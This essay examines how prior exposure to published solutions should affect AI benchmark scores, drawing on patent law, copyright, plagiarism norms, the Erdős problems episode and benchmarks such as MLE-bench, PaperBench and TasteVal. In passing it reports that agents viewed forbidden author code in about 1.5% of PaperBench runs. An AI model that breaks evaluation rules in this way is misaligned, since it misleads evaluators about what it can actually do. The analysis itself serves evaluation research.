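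The engineer's claim would fail even if she had never seen the post or the paper. A publication counts as prior art if interested people with ordinary skill could have found it with reasonable diligence. But if she had read everything ever published about whale sounds and then added something that was not obvious, she would get a patent on the same terms as someone who had read nothing.

### The person who has read everything

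The person of ordinary skill, or skilled person, is a legal fiction. Courts presume that this person knew all the relevant prior art at the relevant time, which no real engineer does.

The best-known picture of this presumption comes from *Application of Fred P. Winslow* (1966), a decision of the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals. Winslow had built a machine that opened plastic bags for filling with a jet of air. An earlier machine by Gerbe did the same but held the stack of bags only with a clamp. Winslow added pins that passed through holes in the bags' flaps. An older patent by Hellman showed envelopes hanging from a rod through holes in their flaps while a jet of air opened them.

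Judge Rich imagined Winslow in his workshop with the earlier patents, "which he is presumed to know", hanging on the walls around him. Winslow wonders how to hold his bags more securely, sees Hellman's envelopes and realizes he can punch holes in his bags. The court upheld the rejection of Winslow's claims, and it did not matter whether he had actually heard of Hellman.

The skilled person knows all of the literature but has only ordinary talent. To decide how much talent is ordinary, US courts consider the problems that come up in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of people who work in the field. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute over car pedals that reached the US Supreme Court, the trial court set the level at a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, and familiarity with pedal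 control systems.

The patent in that case covered an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. The prior art already included Asano's adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, as well as sensors that could be attached to existing pedals. In another patent, Smith advised putting the sensor on a part that does not move, so that its wires would not chafe. The trial court ruled the claim obvious without a full trial. The appeals court overturned that ruling and sent the dispute to trial, partly because Asano had been trying to solve a different problem. The Supreme Court sided with the trial court. It held that an ordinary designer is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and can fit the teachings of several patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

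The Court also held that a solution can be obvious if there was a known need and only a finite number of identified, predictable options to try. But it did not treat every combination of known parts as obvious, since nearly all inventions combine known things. It cited a battery that Adams had invented using only known elements. The prior art had warned against the type of electrodes he used, and the combination worked unexpectedly well.

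The European Patent Office uses a similar figure, the "skilled person". Its examination guidelines describe a practitioner of average ability who knows the field's common general knowledge (roughly what is in its textbooks) and has access to everything else that is public. This person can also carry out routine experiments, and may be a team if the field requires it. European examiners usually start from the closest prior art, work out what technical problem the invention solves, and ask whether the skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not just whether they could have.

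### Hindsight

An examiner reads the application before deciding whether the invention was obvious, and a solution usually looks easier to someone who has just seen it. One can think of this hindsight bias as prior exposure that affects the judge instead of the candidate.

Judge Smith, who dissented in Winslow's case, thought his colleagues had reasoned from hindsight. He pointed out that Hellman's device relied on gravity and would not work lying flat. To get from that device to Winslow's machine, someone had to take only the idea of the rod, turn it into pins, fix them to Gerbe's clamping plate and use two of them to align the bags. Smith argued that each step looked simple only to people who knew where it led. Rich replied that the examiner had merely selected and applied very pertinent prior art.

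The appeals court in the pedal case had tried to control hindsight by treating a combination as obvious only if the prior art, the nature of the problem or the skilled person's knowledge supplied some teaching, suggestion or motivation to make it. The Supreme Court agreed that judges should be wary of hindsight, but rejected rigid rules that keep them from using common sense. Courts can also look at evidence that doesn't depend on how the invention seems to them now. If several firms had tried for years to solve a problem and failed, the solution was probably not obvious, even if it looks simple afterwards.

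Hindsight can also affect evaluators of AI systems. ResearchGym's developers had already read the source papers when they searched the task files for hints of the withheld methods. Someone who knows a method may see a hint in a harmless sentence. They may also underrate an agent that finds the method by itself, because the method now seems obvious.

### AI tools and the skilled person

A language model trained on most published papers comes closer to having read everything than any human inventor does. In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public 15 questions about what AI means for prior art and the skilled person, without taking a position. Because AI systems can generate huge numbers of technical descriptions that no person ever reviews, the USPTO asked whether these should count as prior art. It also asked whether AI tools raise the level of ordinary skill, which would make more inventions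 obvious.

Examiners judge obviousness as of the filing date, so the USPTO also asked how the recency of a model's training data should affect the assessment. This question resembles the debate about contamination. Suppose an examiner gives a model the prior art for a 2019 application and asks for the next step, and the model's answer matches the applicant's invention. If its training data include products and papers from after 2019, the model may be reproducing what the applicant did, in which case its answer would be no evidence that the step was obvious in 2019.

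The public comments were divided, according to Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness In The AI Era* (2025). The High Tech Inventors Alliance argued that AI will generally raise the level of skill in fields where it enhances innovation. Some commenters wanted to consider only models and training data that existed before the filing date. The Innovation Alliance argued that AI should not raise the level at all, because the skilled person already has access to all the relevant prior art.

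The Innovation Alliance's argument is persuasive about knowledge, since a person who has read everything has nothing left to read, but it is less persuasive about skill. A tool that tests a thousand combinations overnight changes what an ordinary engineer can do with the same literature. The distinction between knowledge and skill also matters for research benchmarks, because an agent that tries many solutions may do well even if it has read nothing that the human baseliners hadn't.

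Perritt's *Flash of Inspiration* (2026) raises the extreme possibility that every invention would become obvious if the skilled person had generative AI. The National Law Review's *Obvious to Whom?* gives a reason to doubt this. Even if a tool makes an invention easier to come up with, others' earlier failures and experts' surprise at the result still count as evidence that it was not obvious. The article treats the skilled person as a human who may have whatever AI tools were ordinary at the filing date. Identical applications from 2019 and 2026 could therefore face very different evidence about what was obvious.

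So far the USPTO seems to have kept the traditional standard for the skilled person, usually abbreviated PHOSITA. Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that two officials said the Office's own generative AI tools apply that standard, and that the Office is still watching the case law. The post is undated, but it probably covers the April 29, 2026 webinar with the same officials that Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026) describes.

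The USPTO changed its guidance on who counts as an inventor in November 2025. The new version, which the National Law Review's *Preexamination III* quotes at length, applies one standard to all inventions, whether or not the inventor used AI. Under this guidance, only people can be inventors, and AI systems are instruments they use. The guidance binds examiners but not the courts, as IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) points out.

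### Copyright and unconscious copying

In copyright cases, unlike patent cases, what an author has seen or heard can decide the outcome. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the words of a novel or the code of a program, and only copying infringes it. Independent creation is a defence, so if two photographers take nearly identical pictures of a bridge without seeing each other's work, neither has infringed. A claimant who cannot prove copying directly usually tries to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar.

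A defendant can infringe copyright without remembering the original. In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), a federal court in New York compared George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons in 1963. Judge Richard Owen did not think Harrison had copied the song deliberately, but Harrison had known it and the melodies were almost the same. Owen concluded that Harrison had subconsciously recognised a tune that worked, without remembering where it came from, and ruled that this was still infringement.

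The case is analogous to that of language models, which can reproduce training text without any record of its source. Evaluators who followed Owen would check whether a model's training data included a winner's write-up and how closely the model's solution matched it, regardless of whether the model could identify the write-up as a source.

Copyright does not protect ideas or methods. An agent that remembers a Kaggle winner's strategy and writes its own code for it copies nothing that copyright covers. MLE-bench's check for copied code would not detect this either, though the strategy may be the most valuable thing to borrow for a benchmark.

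### Citation and rediscovery

In research, as in patent law, whether a result is new depends on the public record. But whether a researcher behaved properly depends partly on what she knew, as in copyright law. US federal rules on research misconduct define plagiarism as taking other people's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit, and they don't count honest error as misconduct. A researcher may use any published method if she cites it. If she unknowingly repeats an old result, she has done nothing dishonest, but she gets little credit for discovering it.

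In 1994, the journal *Diabetes Care* published a paper by Mary Tai that presented a way to calculate the area under a patient's glucose curve. Readers pointed out that it was the trapezoidal rule, a standard technique in introductory calculus. They could conclude that the method was not new without accusing Tai of copying.

The table compares what happens when someone reproduces a published result:

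| | Has never seen the original | Has seen the original |
|---|---|---|
| Patent law | No patent | No patent |
| Copyright | No infringement | Infringement if they copy protected expression, even unconsciously |
| Research norms | No misconduct, but little credit for discovery | Acceptable with a citation; can be plagiarism without one |

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

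GPT-5 had done something useful, because it found solutions that were hard to find and that even Bloom, who runs the site, had missed. But this was not a discovery by the standards of patent examiners or mathematicians, because the solutions were already public, and it did not matter that Bloom had not read them.

AI systems produced new proofs within a few months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle solved problem 728 with little human help. People who searched the literature found similar results with similar proofs, but no earlier solution. Later that month, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 281. A reader then noticed that the result followed from theorems published decades earlier, although the model's proof was different.

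The proof of Problem 281 earns little credit as a discovery because the result turned out to be old. But if the model worked out its own route, the proof is almost as good a sign of what it can do on open problems as if the result had been new. GPT-5's literature search in October also produced old results, but it was evidence only of skill at searching.

A new proof can be difficult to tell from a remembered one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues used Google's Gemini to work through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They resolved 13, of which eight already had solutions in the literature, while the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model presents a proof from its training data as its own. As with Harrison's song, this can happen without anyone intending to copy.

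### Uncredited methods in AI-written research

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for the same problem in research proposals. In an earlier experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts who had no particular reason to suspect copying rated a language model's proposals as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

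The experts examined 50 documents, all written by AI systems. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 using Si and colleagues' code and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers. The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original proposal, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers piece by piece. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check those cases.

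The source papers' authors confirmed a score of 5 for seven documents and a score of 4 for five others, together 24% of the total. The figure is 36% when it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases include two of Si and colleagues' four examples and three of The AI Scientist's ten.

One example from Si and colleagues proposed a way to measure a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Its method corresponded step by step to the one in a published paper, but with different names for the parts, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The paper's authors agreed that the methods matched.

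The software that generated the proposals had a plagiarism check of its own, which searched a database of papers and discarded proposals that were too similar to one of them. It removed only about 1%. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested how often models could detect the copying:

| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
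|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source, side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Only what the model remembered from training | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search of the paper database | 51.3% | 68.5% |

The models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. GPT-4o scored better from memory, possibly because it had written the copies. Neither the academic search system OpenScholar nor the commercial service Turnitin detected any copies in a smaller set of 36. These results are from 2025 and used older models, so current systems may search better.

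The 24% figure comes from only 12 cases out of 50. The 95% interval is roughly 14% to 37%, and that assumes the documents were a random sample, which they were not. People who expect plagiarism may also see too much of it, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed other sources, so Gupta and Pruthi regard their result as a probable lower bound.

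The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison. If experts searched 50 proposals by doctoral students with the same suspicion, they would probably find some overlap too. Without knowing how much, we can't say that AI systems borrow more than people do.

Similarity alone also does not establish that a model copied. The model might have been trained on the source, been given it during the initial search for related papers, or arrived at the same method independently. The distinction would matter to a copyright court, but not to a reviewer who only has to decide whether the proposal is new, because the method was already public in all of these cases.

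### Why a discovery standard does not settle what a score means

Patent examiners and reviewers assess novelty by comparing work with the public record, regardless of what its author remembers, so they can easily apply the same test to people and AI systems. If an agent claims to have found a better training method, evaluators can search the literature for that method as they would if a human researcher made the claim. They don't need access to the model's training data, and they should not mark the agent down because its model was trained on the whole field's literature.

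Forecasting how an agent will do on new tasks also requires knowing how much of its gain came from published work. Suppose the older methods for a problem score 70, a published paper reaches 80, and two agents each reach 84. The first agent's model had trained on the paper, so the agent rebuilt the method from memory and improved on it by 4 points. The second agent's model had not trained on the paper, and the agent gained all 14 points by itself. Both results beat the published one by 4 points, and a patent examiner would have no reason to prefer either. But on an unsolved problem, no paper will provide the first 10 points, so the second agent is likely to do better.

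If both agents had stopped at 80, neither would have discovered anything new. The first would have shown that it can implement a method it remembers, while the second would have shown that it can do the research behind a published paper. A novelty search would not reveal this difference.

A real advance over the public record is still useful evidence about ability. If no published source contains the complete solution, contamination cannot explain the whole result. However, the search for earlier work has to be thorough, as the Erdős problems show, and the result has to be sound, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues doubted for several of their agent's wins. The number of failed attempts also matters. Five apparently new solutions from 700 problems are a contribution to mathematics, but they do not suggest that the same system would solve the next problem on the list.

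Most benchmark tasks do not require a discovery. Even a perfect PaperBench submission adds nothing to the public record, because it only reproduces published work. MLE-bench awards medals for matching scores on old leaderboards, often with solutions that anyone can now read about. It also compares agents with contestants who could not have read later work. Patent law avoids this mismatch by judging each claim against what was public before its filing date.

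Patent examiners can ignore what an inventor has read because they give no credit for reproducing public work. An agent that rebuilt a contest winner's published solution today would get no patent for it, whether or not its model had seen the write-up, but MLE-bench might give it a gold medal. Patent practice therefore doesn't show that evaluators should ignore what a model trained on.

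## Whether AI systems should face a stricter rule than humans

The usual argument against discounting benchmark scores that rest on published solutions is that human experts have read the literature too, and nobody marks them down for it. The mathematician Alan Turing made an early version of this argument in a 1947 lecture, asking for "fair play" for machines when people test their intelligence. "A human mathematician has always undergone an extensive training," he said, and he compared that training to loading programs into a machine. He added that nobody adds very much to human knowledge, so it would be odd to expect more of a machine.

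Applied to research benchmarks, the argument for parity runs as follows:

1. Human baseliners have prior exposure to the material in a benchmark.
2. Evaluators do not discount the baseliners' scores for it.
3. Evaluators should treat like cases alike.
4. No relevant difference separates the baseliners' prior exposure from a model's.
5. Therefore, evaluators should not discount a model's score for prior exposure.

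The conclusion follows only if "prior exposure" means the same thing in every line. If it means domain-level exposure, the argument is hard to fault, but it supports only the modest conclusion that evaluators should not mark a model down for training on textbooks and the field's papers. When a model has trained on a contest's winning write-up, the argument can defend its score only if the term means item-level exposure throughout, and on that reading the first two premises are doubtful.

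### Whether baseliners see solutions and keep their marks

Kaggle contestants could not have read the winners' write-ups of a contest that was still running, and PaperBench does not report what its participants had read. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark of how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results, deliberately rules out item-level exposure. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks, required that no solution exist online, and kept the tasks private. They recruited 24 experts and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. During that time the experts knew the problem only in outline. The reading gave them extra domain-level exposure, which Jaffe and Sherburn wanted because it makes the baseline stronger.

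Evaluators clearly do not subtract points for human baseliners' domain-level exposure, but it is much less clear that they knowingly overlook item-level exposure. METR and TasteVal kept the tasks away from their baseliners, so there was no such exposure to overlook. PaperBench's human scores stand because nobody has reported what the participants knew, not because evaluators found that they had seen the code and decided that it did not matter.

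Suppose a human baseliner had studied the solution and the evaluators let her score stand. To be consistent, they could either ignore the model's exposure too or correct both scores. Correcting both is better, because ignoring both exposures leaves two inflated scores whose difference may favour the wrong side.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, warns that a badly run human test may produce an artificially low baseline and make a model seem more dangerous than it is. If the people taking the test had already seen the solutions, their scores would be too high and the model would seem less dangerous than it is.

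### What makes two cases alike

Almost everyone agrees that evaluators should treat similar cases the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. These conditions apply only during the test, so evaluators could meet all of them with a model that had trained on the solution.

Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads Turing's lecture as a protest against judging machines more harshly than people at the same task. He calls this unfair if other things are equal, but raises the worry that they may not be. He also accepts that separate standards can be legitimate. For example, people might reasonably demand more of driverless cars than of human drivers.

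Turing complained that his critics would forgive a mathematician who blundered while trying out a new technique but would show a machine no mercy. That complaint is about a machine's failures, whereas discounting results for contamination concerns its successes. The training he had in mind was also general instruction, so his argument does not cover a mathematician who had seen the proof the night before.

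Estrada notes that one can call a standard unfair without claiming that the machine thinks. An inconsistent benchmark standard mostly harms the people who rely on the scores. For them, a difference between people and models is relevant only if it changes how much they can infer from a score about performance on new tasks.

### How much models read and remember

The most obvious difference between human researchers and AI systems is how much text they can memorise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) points out in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that people who set exams assume candidates cannot memorise vast collections of text related to the questions, but this assumption is unsafe for language models.

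Defenders of parity can reply that a large memory is part of the ability. People don't discount the work of a doctor with an exceptional memory, and a company would be glad of an assistant that knew an obscure paper containing the solution to its problem. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argues that exam results do not show that a model has the reasoning skills that human candidates need, but concedes that shallower reasoning may be enough for some real work. It may not be enough for a question about the legal consequences of a new technology, because the model then has little to draw on.

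The reply succeeds for domain-level exposure. But reading more also makes it likelier that a candidate has met the test's solutions. Suppose that a field has 10,000 papers and a benchmark uses 20 of them, chosen at random. A researcher who has read 300 papers will on average have read 0.6 of the 20, while a model that trained on 9,000 will have met 18. A rule that ignored prior exposure would then be almost harmless for her score and could transform the model's. (If evaluators give specialists the papers they feel most confident about, as PaperBench did, the human figure will be higher, though probably still far below 18.)

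These invented figures give the number of encounters but not how much each one helps. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained needed around 100 copies of a test before their scores jumped, and a person may learn more from one careful reading than a model does from one pass. The difference in scale therefore justifies more suspicion of a model's score, but evaluators cannot use it to calculate how many points to subtract.

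### What a person can report and a developer may not

An evaluator can ask a human baseliner whether she has read a paper, but asking a model is of little use because it has no reliable record of its training. Its developer may not know either, or may decline to answer. Mitchell reports that OpenAI would not describe the data behind GPT-4. The company said it had searched the data for exact pieces of the test questions, a method that misses near-copies. Critics also found that GPT-4 did substantially better on coding problems published before its training data ended in 2021 than on later ones. The same problem applies to any model with undisclosed training data, since outsiders cannot check whether it trained on the test, as *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* observes.

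Tests for indirect signs of contamination give results that depend heavily on the method. Reddy M examined 513 questions from a well-known multiple-choice test. A web search flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated. A second method, which asked six models to fill in a hidden word from the question or a hidden wrong answer, flagged 72.5% on average. The web search may miss training text that is hard to find online, while the second method may flag a question because its missing word is easy to guess. The audit's estimate of the gain from exposure is also uncertain, because it multiplies accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. Reddy M concludes that developers arguably have a duty to disclose contamination that materially affects their scores.

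One can reply that people cannot reliably report what they have read. George Harrison did not know where his melody came from, and METR's baseliners spent much of their time looking up things they had presumably once known. A developer that kept complete records of its training data could do better than any person, because it could search them for a contest's write-up, while nobody can search everything an engineer has read. Spiesberger and colleagues did this kind of search for Olmo 3, whose training data are public.

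This difference would reverse if developers disclosed their training data. It justifies caution about a model whose developer won't say what it was trained on, but it is a poor reason to hold all AI systems to a stricter rule permanently.

### One exposure shared by every run

Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task. Six human candidates would probably have read different things, but a model's six runs all use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. If training included the solution, every run starts with whatever the model retained of it.

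A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that each person, and the model, has a chance π of having met a task's solution, which adds g points to the score. The expected inflation of the average score is π · g in both cases. But the inflation of an average over n people with independent reading has a standard deviation of

g · √(π(1 − π) / n),

while the inflation of the model's average has a standard deviation of

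g · √(π(1 − π)),

however many times the evaluators run it. If π is 30%, g is 20 points and n is 6, the expected inflation is 6 points for both. The standard deviation is 3.7 points for the people and 9.2 for the model. More runs reduce the ordinary noise in the model's score but not this uncertainty, so six runs that agree closely can give evaluators false confidence. TasteVal avoids the problem because its tasks are new. Evaluators who ran an agent repeatedly on a 2013 contest would not.

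Defenders of parity can point out that every copy of the model that customers use has the same memory, so the shared exposure is a real feature of the product. But remembering a solution to the 2013 whale contest helps those copies with that contest and little else. Shared memory also makes evaluation easier, because evaluators only have to measure a model's exposure gain once, whereas each new baseliner has a different reading history.

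Human baselines can have a similar weakness if evaluators keep only the best attempt, as they did for PaperBench. If each of three people has a 30% chance of having seen the solution, the probability that at least one has seen it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. So part of the apparent difference between people and models comes from how evaluators combine attempts.

### A career as separate evidence

Many of TasteVal's baseliners had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. If one of them had somehow seen a task's solution beforehand, her score on that task would be suspect, but her earlier work would still be evidence that she can do research. A newly released model has no earlier work to provide such evidence.

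VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* argues that people build up skills in layers over years, and that exams do not test the lower layers thoroughly because examiners assume people have them. A language model may reach the answer without those skills. Mitchell, whom the article quotes, thinks people are "presumably" solving the problems in a more general way, but the exam does not check that assumption.

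Models can build up a track record too. Jaffe and Sherburn measure research taste by how much computing time a candidate's experiments need to reach a given score. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to do equally well. The tasks were new, so memory of their solutions cannot explain this. A person's career provides the same kind of evidence, but this result comes from only seven tasks, because the model refused the eighth. The tasks were also deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research.

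A human researcher's track record can also mislead, because her name on a successful paper does not show which of its ideas were hers. Still, most experienced baseliners have years of varied work behind them, while a new model's developer may have changed its training in ways that make its predecessor's record a poor guide. This difference will shrink for any model that does well on enough unfamiliar tasks.

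### Tests that assume human limits

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal argument. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without holding f*. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will reveal the mistake when asked to define one.

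Keystone questions are sure to test a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model can answer every question correctly and still interpret the concept incorrectly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding". In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not fit it.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They misjudged whether an example was valid about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All seven models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The paper also treats it as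 true by definition that a person who passes the "keystone", here the definition question, can use the concept, but many teachers have met students who can recite a definition and cannot apply it.

Changing a test to defeat memorisation can make it unfair in a new way. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles, in which the solver must continue a pattern such as ABC to ABE. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool, so the drop did not show that they were unable to see analogies. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the alphabet.

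The assumption about human misunderstandings matters less for research benchmarks than for exams. Describing a good detector is not enough to pass a Kaggle contest, because the detector has to work on hidden data. The assumption about memory matters more for benchmarks, because evaluators reuse a contest's leaderboard after the winners have published their solutions.

### The complaint that AI systems face lower standards

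Some critics think AI systems already face lower standards than people do. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, make this case by comparing AI evaluations with university admission tests and bar exams. AI evaluations have no proctors, identity checks or appeals. Developers can train on the test questions, submit as many times as they like and publish only their best results, often without breaking any accepted norm, whereas a human candidate who did the same would be disqualified.

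Careless test design can also lower a model's score. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that can each solve half of all tasks. If the test includes only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second scores zero. They similarly object to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage to models tested later.

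They propose running AI evaluations like proctored exams. Questions would stay secret until the test, all models would run in the same sealed environment, and organisers would retire and publish questions after use. They expect objections about cost and about losing the open benchmarks that researchers use to find errors, and would keep retired questions available for practice. Timing is a harder problem, because the fairest comparison would test all models at once on questions written before any of them came out, but models from different rounds would then be hard to compare. Their prototype mostly scores models on request, and they accept the risk that a developer's new model has learned from questions used to test that developer's older models.

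The demand for parity and this complaint can both be right about the same benchmark, because they concern different parts of a test. MLE-bench has stricter rules for agents about reusing other people's code than Kaggle has for contestants. But AI developers often have more freedom than exam candidates in how the test is run, since they can choose which version of a system to enter, how often to enter it, and which results to publish.

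Neither supports ignoring a model's prior exposure to specific test items, and exam boards do not ignore such exposure in people. Evaluators who followed the exam boards' example would be stricter with both models and humans.

### One standard with unequal burdens of evidence

The proposed differences between people and machines do not justify separate standards, but several affect how much evidence a score provides. This suggests that evaluators should judge every score by whether it supports a conclusion about new tasks, and expect more supporting evidence where prior exposure is likely and other evidence is limited. At present, that usually means expecting more evidence for AI systems' scores.

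An invented example shows how one standard can produce unequal burdens. Suppose that a candidate who can do new research tasks passes a benchmark 90% of the time, and one who cannot, but may have met the solutions, passes 45% of the time. A pass then doubles the odds that the candidate is able. Before the test, an evaluator thinks it 80% likely that an experienced researcher is able, because of her career, and 50% likely for a new model:

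| Candidate and test | Odds before | Effect of a pass | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, old public tasks | 4 to 1 | × 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| New model, old public tasks | 1 to 1 | × 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| New model, new private tasks | 1 to 1 | × 8 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

In the last row, a candidate who lacks the ability passes only about 11% of the time, because there is no solution to remember. The evaluator treats a pass on the old tasks the same way for both candidates, but the model needs a better test to reach the same confidence. A student with no track record would start at 1 to 1 and face the same burden as the model, while a model with a long record on private tasks might start at 4 to 1 and need no more evidence than the researcher does.

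A developer might object that this is the old double standard under another name. That would be fair if the burden of proof stayed the same whatever the developer disclosed, but not if it falls as the developer provides evidence. A developer might also object that nobody can prove a model has never seen something. Such proof is unnecessary, because a good result on new tasks makes most of the old exposure irrelevant.

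There is also a practical case for holding AI systems to a stricter rule. *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that checking whether AI systems meet a standard of honesty could take far fewer resources than checking whether people do. Evidence about ability also seems easier to gather from AI systems. Evaluators can give a model a hundred reworded versions of a task and clear its notes between runs, whereas a person remembers the first version when she sees the second. *Truthful AI* adds that people may care more about protecting a human right to lie than a similar right for machines. Similarly, demanding an engineer's complete reading history would invade her privacy, but a developer usually has weaker grounds for refusing to describe its model's training data.

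The middle view requires judgement, and a sceptic can abuse it by raising the standard of proof each time a model meets it. One safeguard is for sceptics to state in advance what result would convince them. Someone who dismissed public benchmarks because the model might have read the answers, and then dismissed TasteVal, would need a new reason, such as its small number of tasks.

### What each kind of error costs

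*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two opposite mistakes about machines: reading human-like qualities into their behaviour too easily, and dismissing an ability because the machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way. Evaluators can make similar mistakes about prior exposure. If they count recall of a solution as research skill, they will overstate what the system can do next. Discounting all recall may lead them to understate it, because much practical work consists of finding a known method and adapting it.

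People can both overrate and underrate the same performance. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's account of her 2025 keynote lecture, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse failed if it could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. It stopped tapping when it saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. People who believed the horse could do arithmetic overrated it, but anyone who then dismissed it as a fraud would have missed its remarkable ability to read faces.

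Mitchell also describes experiments with coloured-grid puzzles in which accuracy was an unreliable measure of AI models' reasoning. When the models received the grids as text, they stated the intended rule for only about 70% of their correct answers, compared with about 90% for people. Their accuracy therefore overstated how well they had grasped the concepts. When they received the grids as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the size of the grid, so accuracy understated their reasoning.

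Which error is worse depends on the decision. Take the new model from the table, which is 67% likely to be able to do new research tasks. Let C be the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss if the model is capable and nobody took any. Precautions are worthwhile if the probability that the model is capable exceeds

C / (C + L).

If L is nine times C, this threshold is 10%, so 67% is more than enough. But suppose a company wants to let the model run research without supervision, and the harm from a failure would be three times the benefit of a success. By the same reasoning, the company should wait until the probability exceeds 75%. The same score therefore justifies precautions but not unsupervised research. It would be a mistake for a safety team to discard the score because of possible contamination, or for a company to take it at face value.

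Such scores can also change forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn entered their trend, in which the leading models' multiplier doubled every 3.0 months, into an existing forecasting model. This raised the probability of runaway progress driven by better research taste alone from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks resemble research at leading companies. When they looked only at final scores, ignoring computing time, the doubling time was 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The forecast would have moved too far if contamination had inflated the most recent models' multipliers, but evaluators who wrongly dismissed those models' gains as recall might have seen no reason to change it at all.

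## Benchmark rules that treat prior reading consistently

Evaluators who want one standard for people and AI systems have to decide what candidates may consult, what to ask them about earlier reading, and which tasks to use. Current rules mostly cover what a candidate looks up during the attempt and do little about what a person or model already knew.

### Rules about sources during the attempt

PaperBench comes closest to having the same rule for people and agents, since it bars both from the authors' code and online replications. Starace and colleagues wanted to measure whether candidates could build the experiments from scratch, since an earlier benchmark already tested whether agents could run existing research code.

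A text search of the agents' logs found 10 violations in 646 runs, or about 1.5%. Such a search would miss a copy of the code at an address that isn't on the list. It also needs a log, and a person's browsing doesn't produce one unless evaluators record her screen, as METR did.

MLE-bench forbids agents to view other people's solutions, and Chan and colleagues back this up with two checks. The first uses a plagiarism detector called Dolos to compare an agent's code with the top 50 notebooks. Dolos ignores variable and function names, so an agent cannot hide copying by renaming them. It scores similarity by how many sequences of 23 code tokens two files share. An agent that rewrites a winner's idea in its own code will usually stay well below the 60% limit.

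In the second check, a language model reads the agent's logs and code for signs of cheating. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions for writing predictions by hand, and human reviewers found that all were false alarms. People therefore still need to read logs even with automatic checks.

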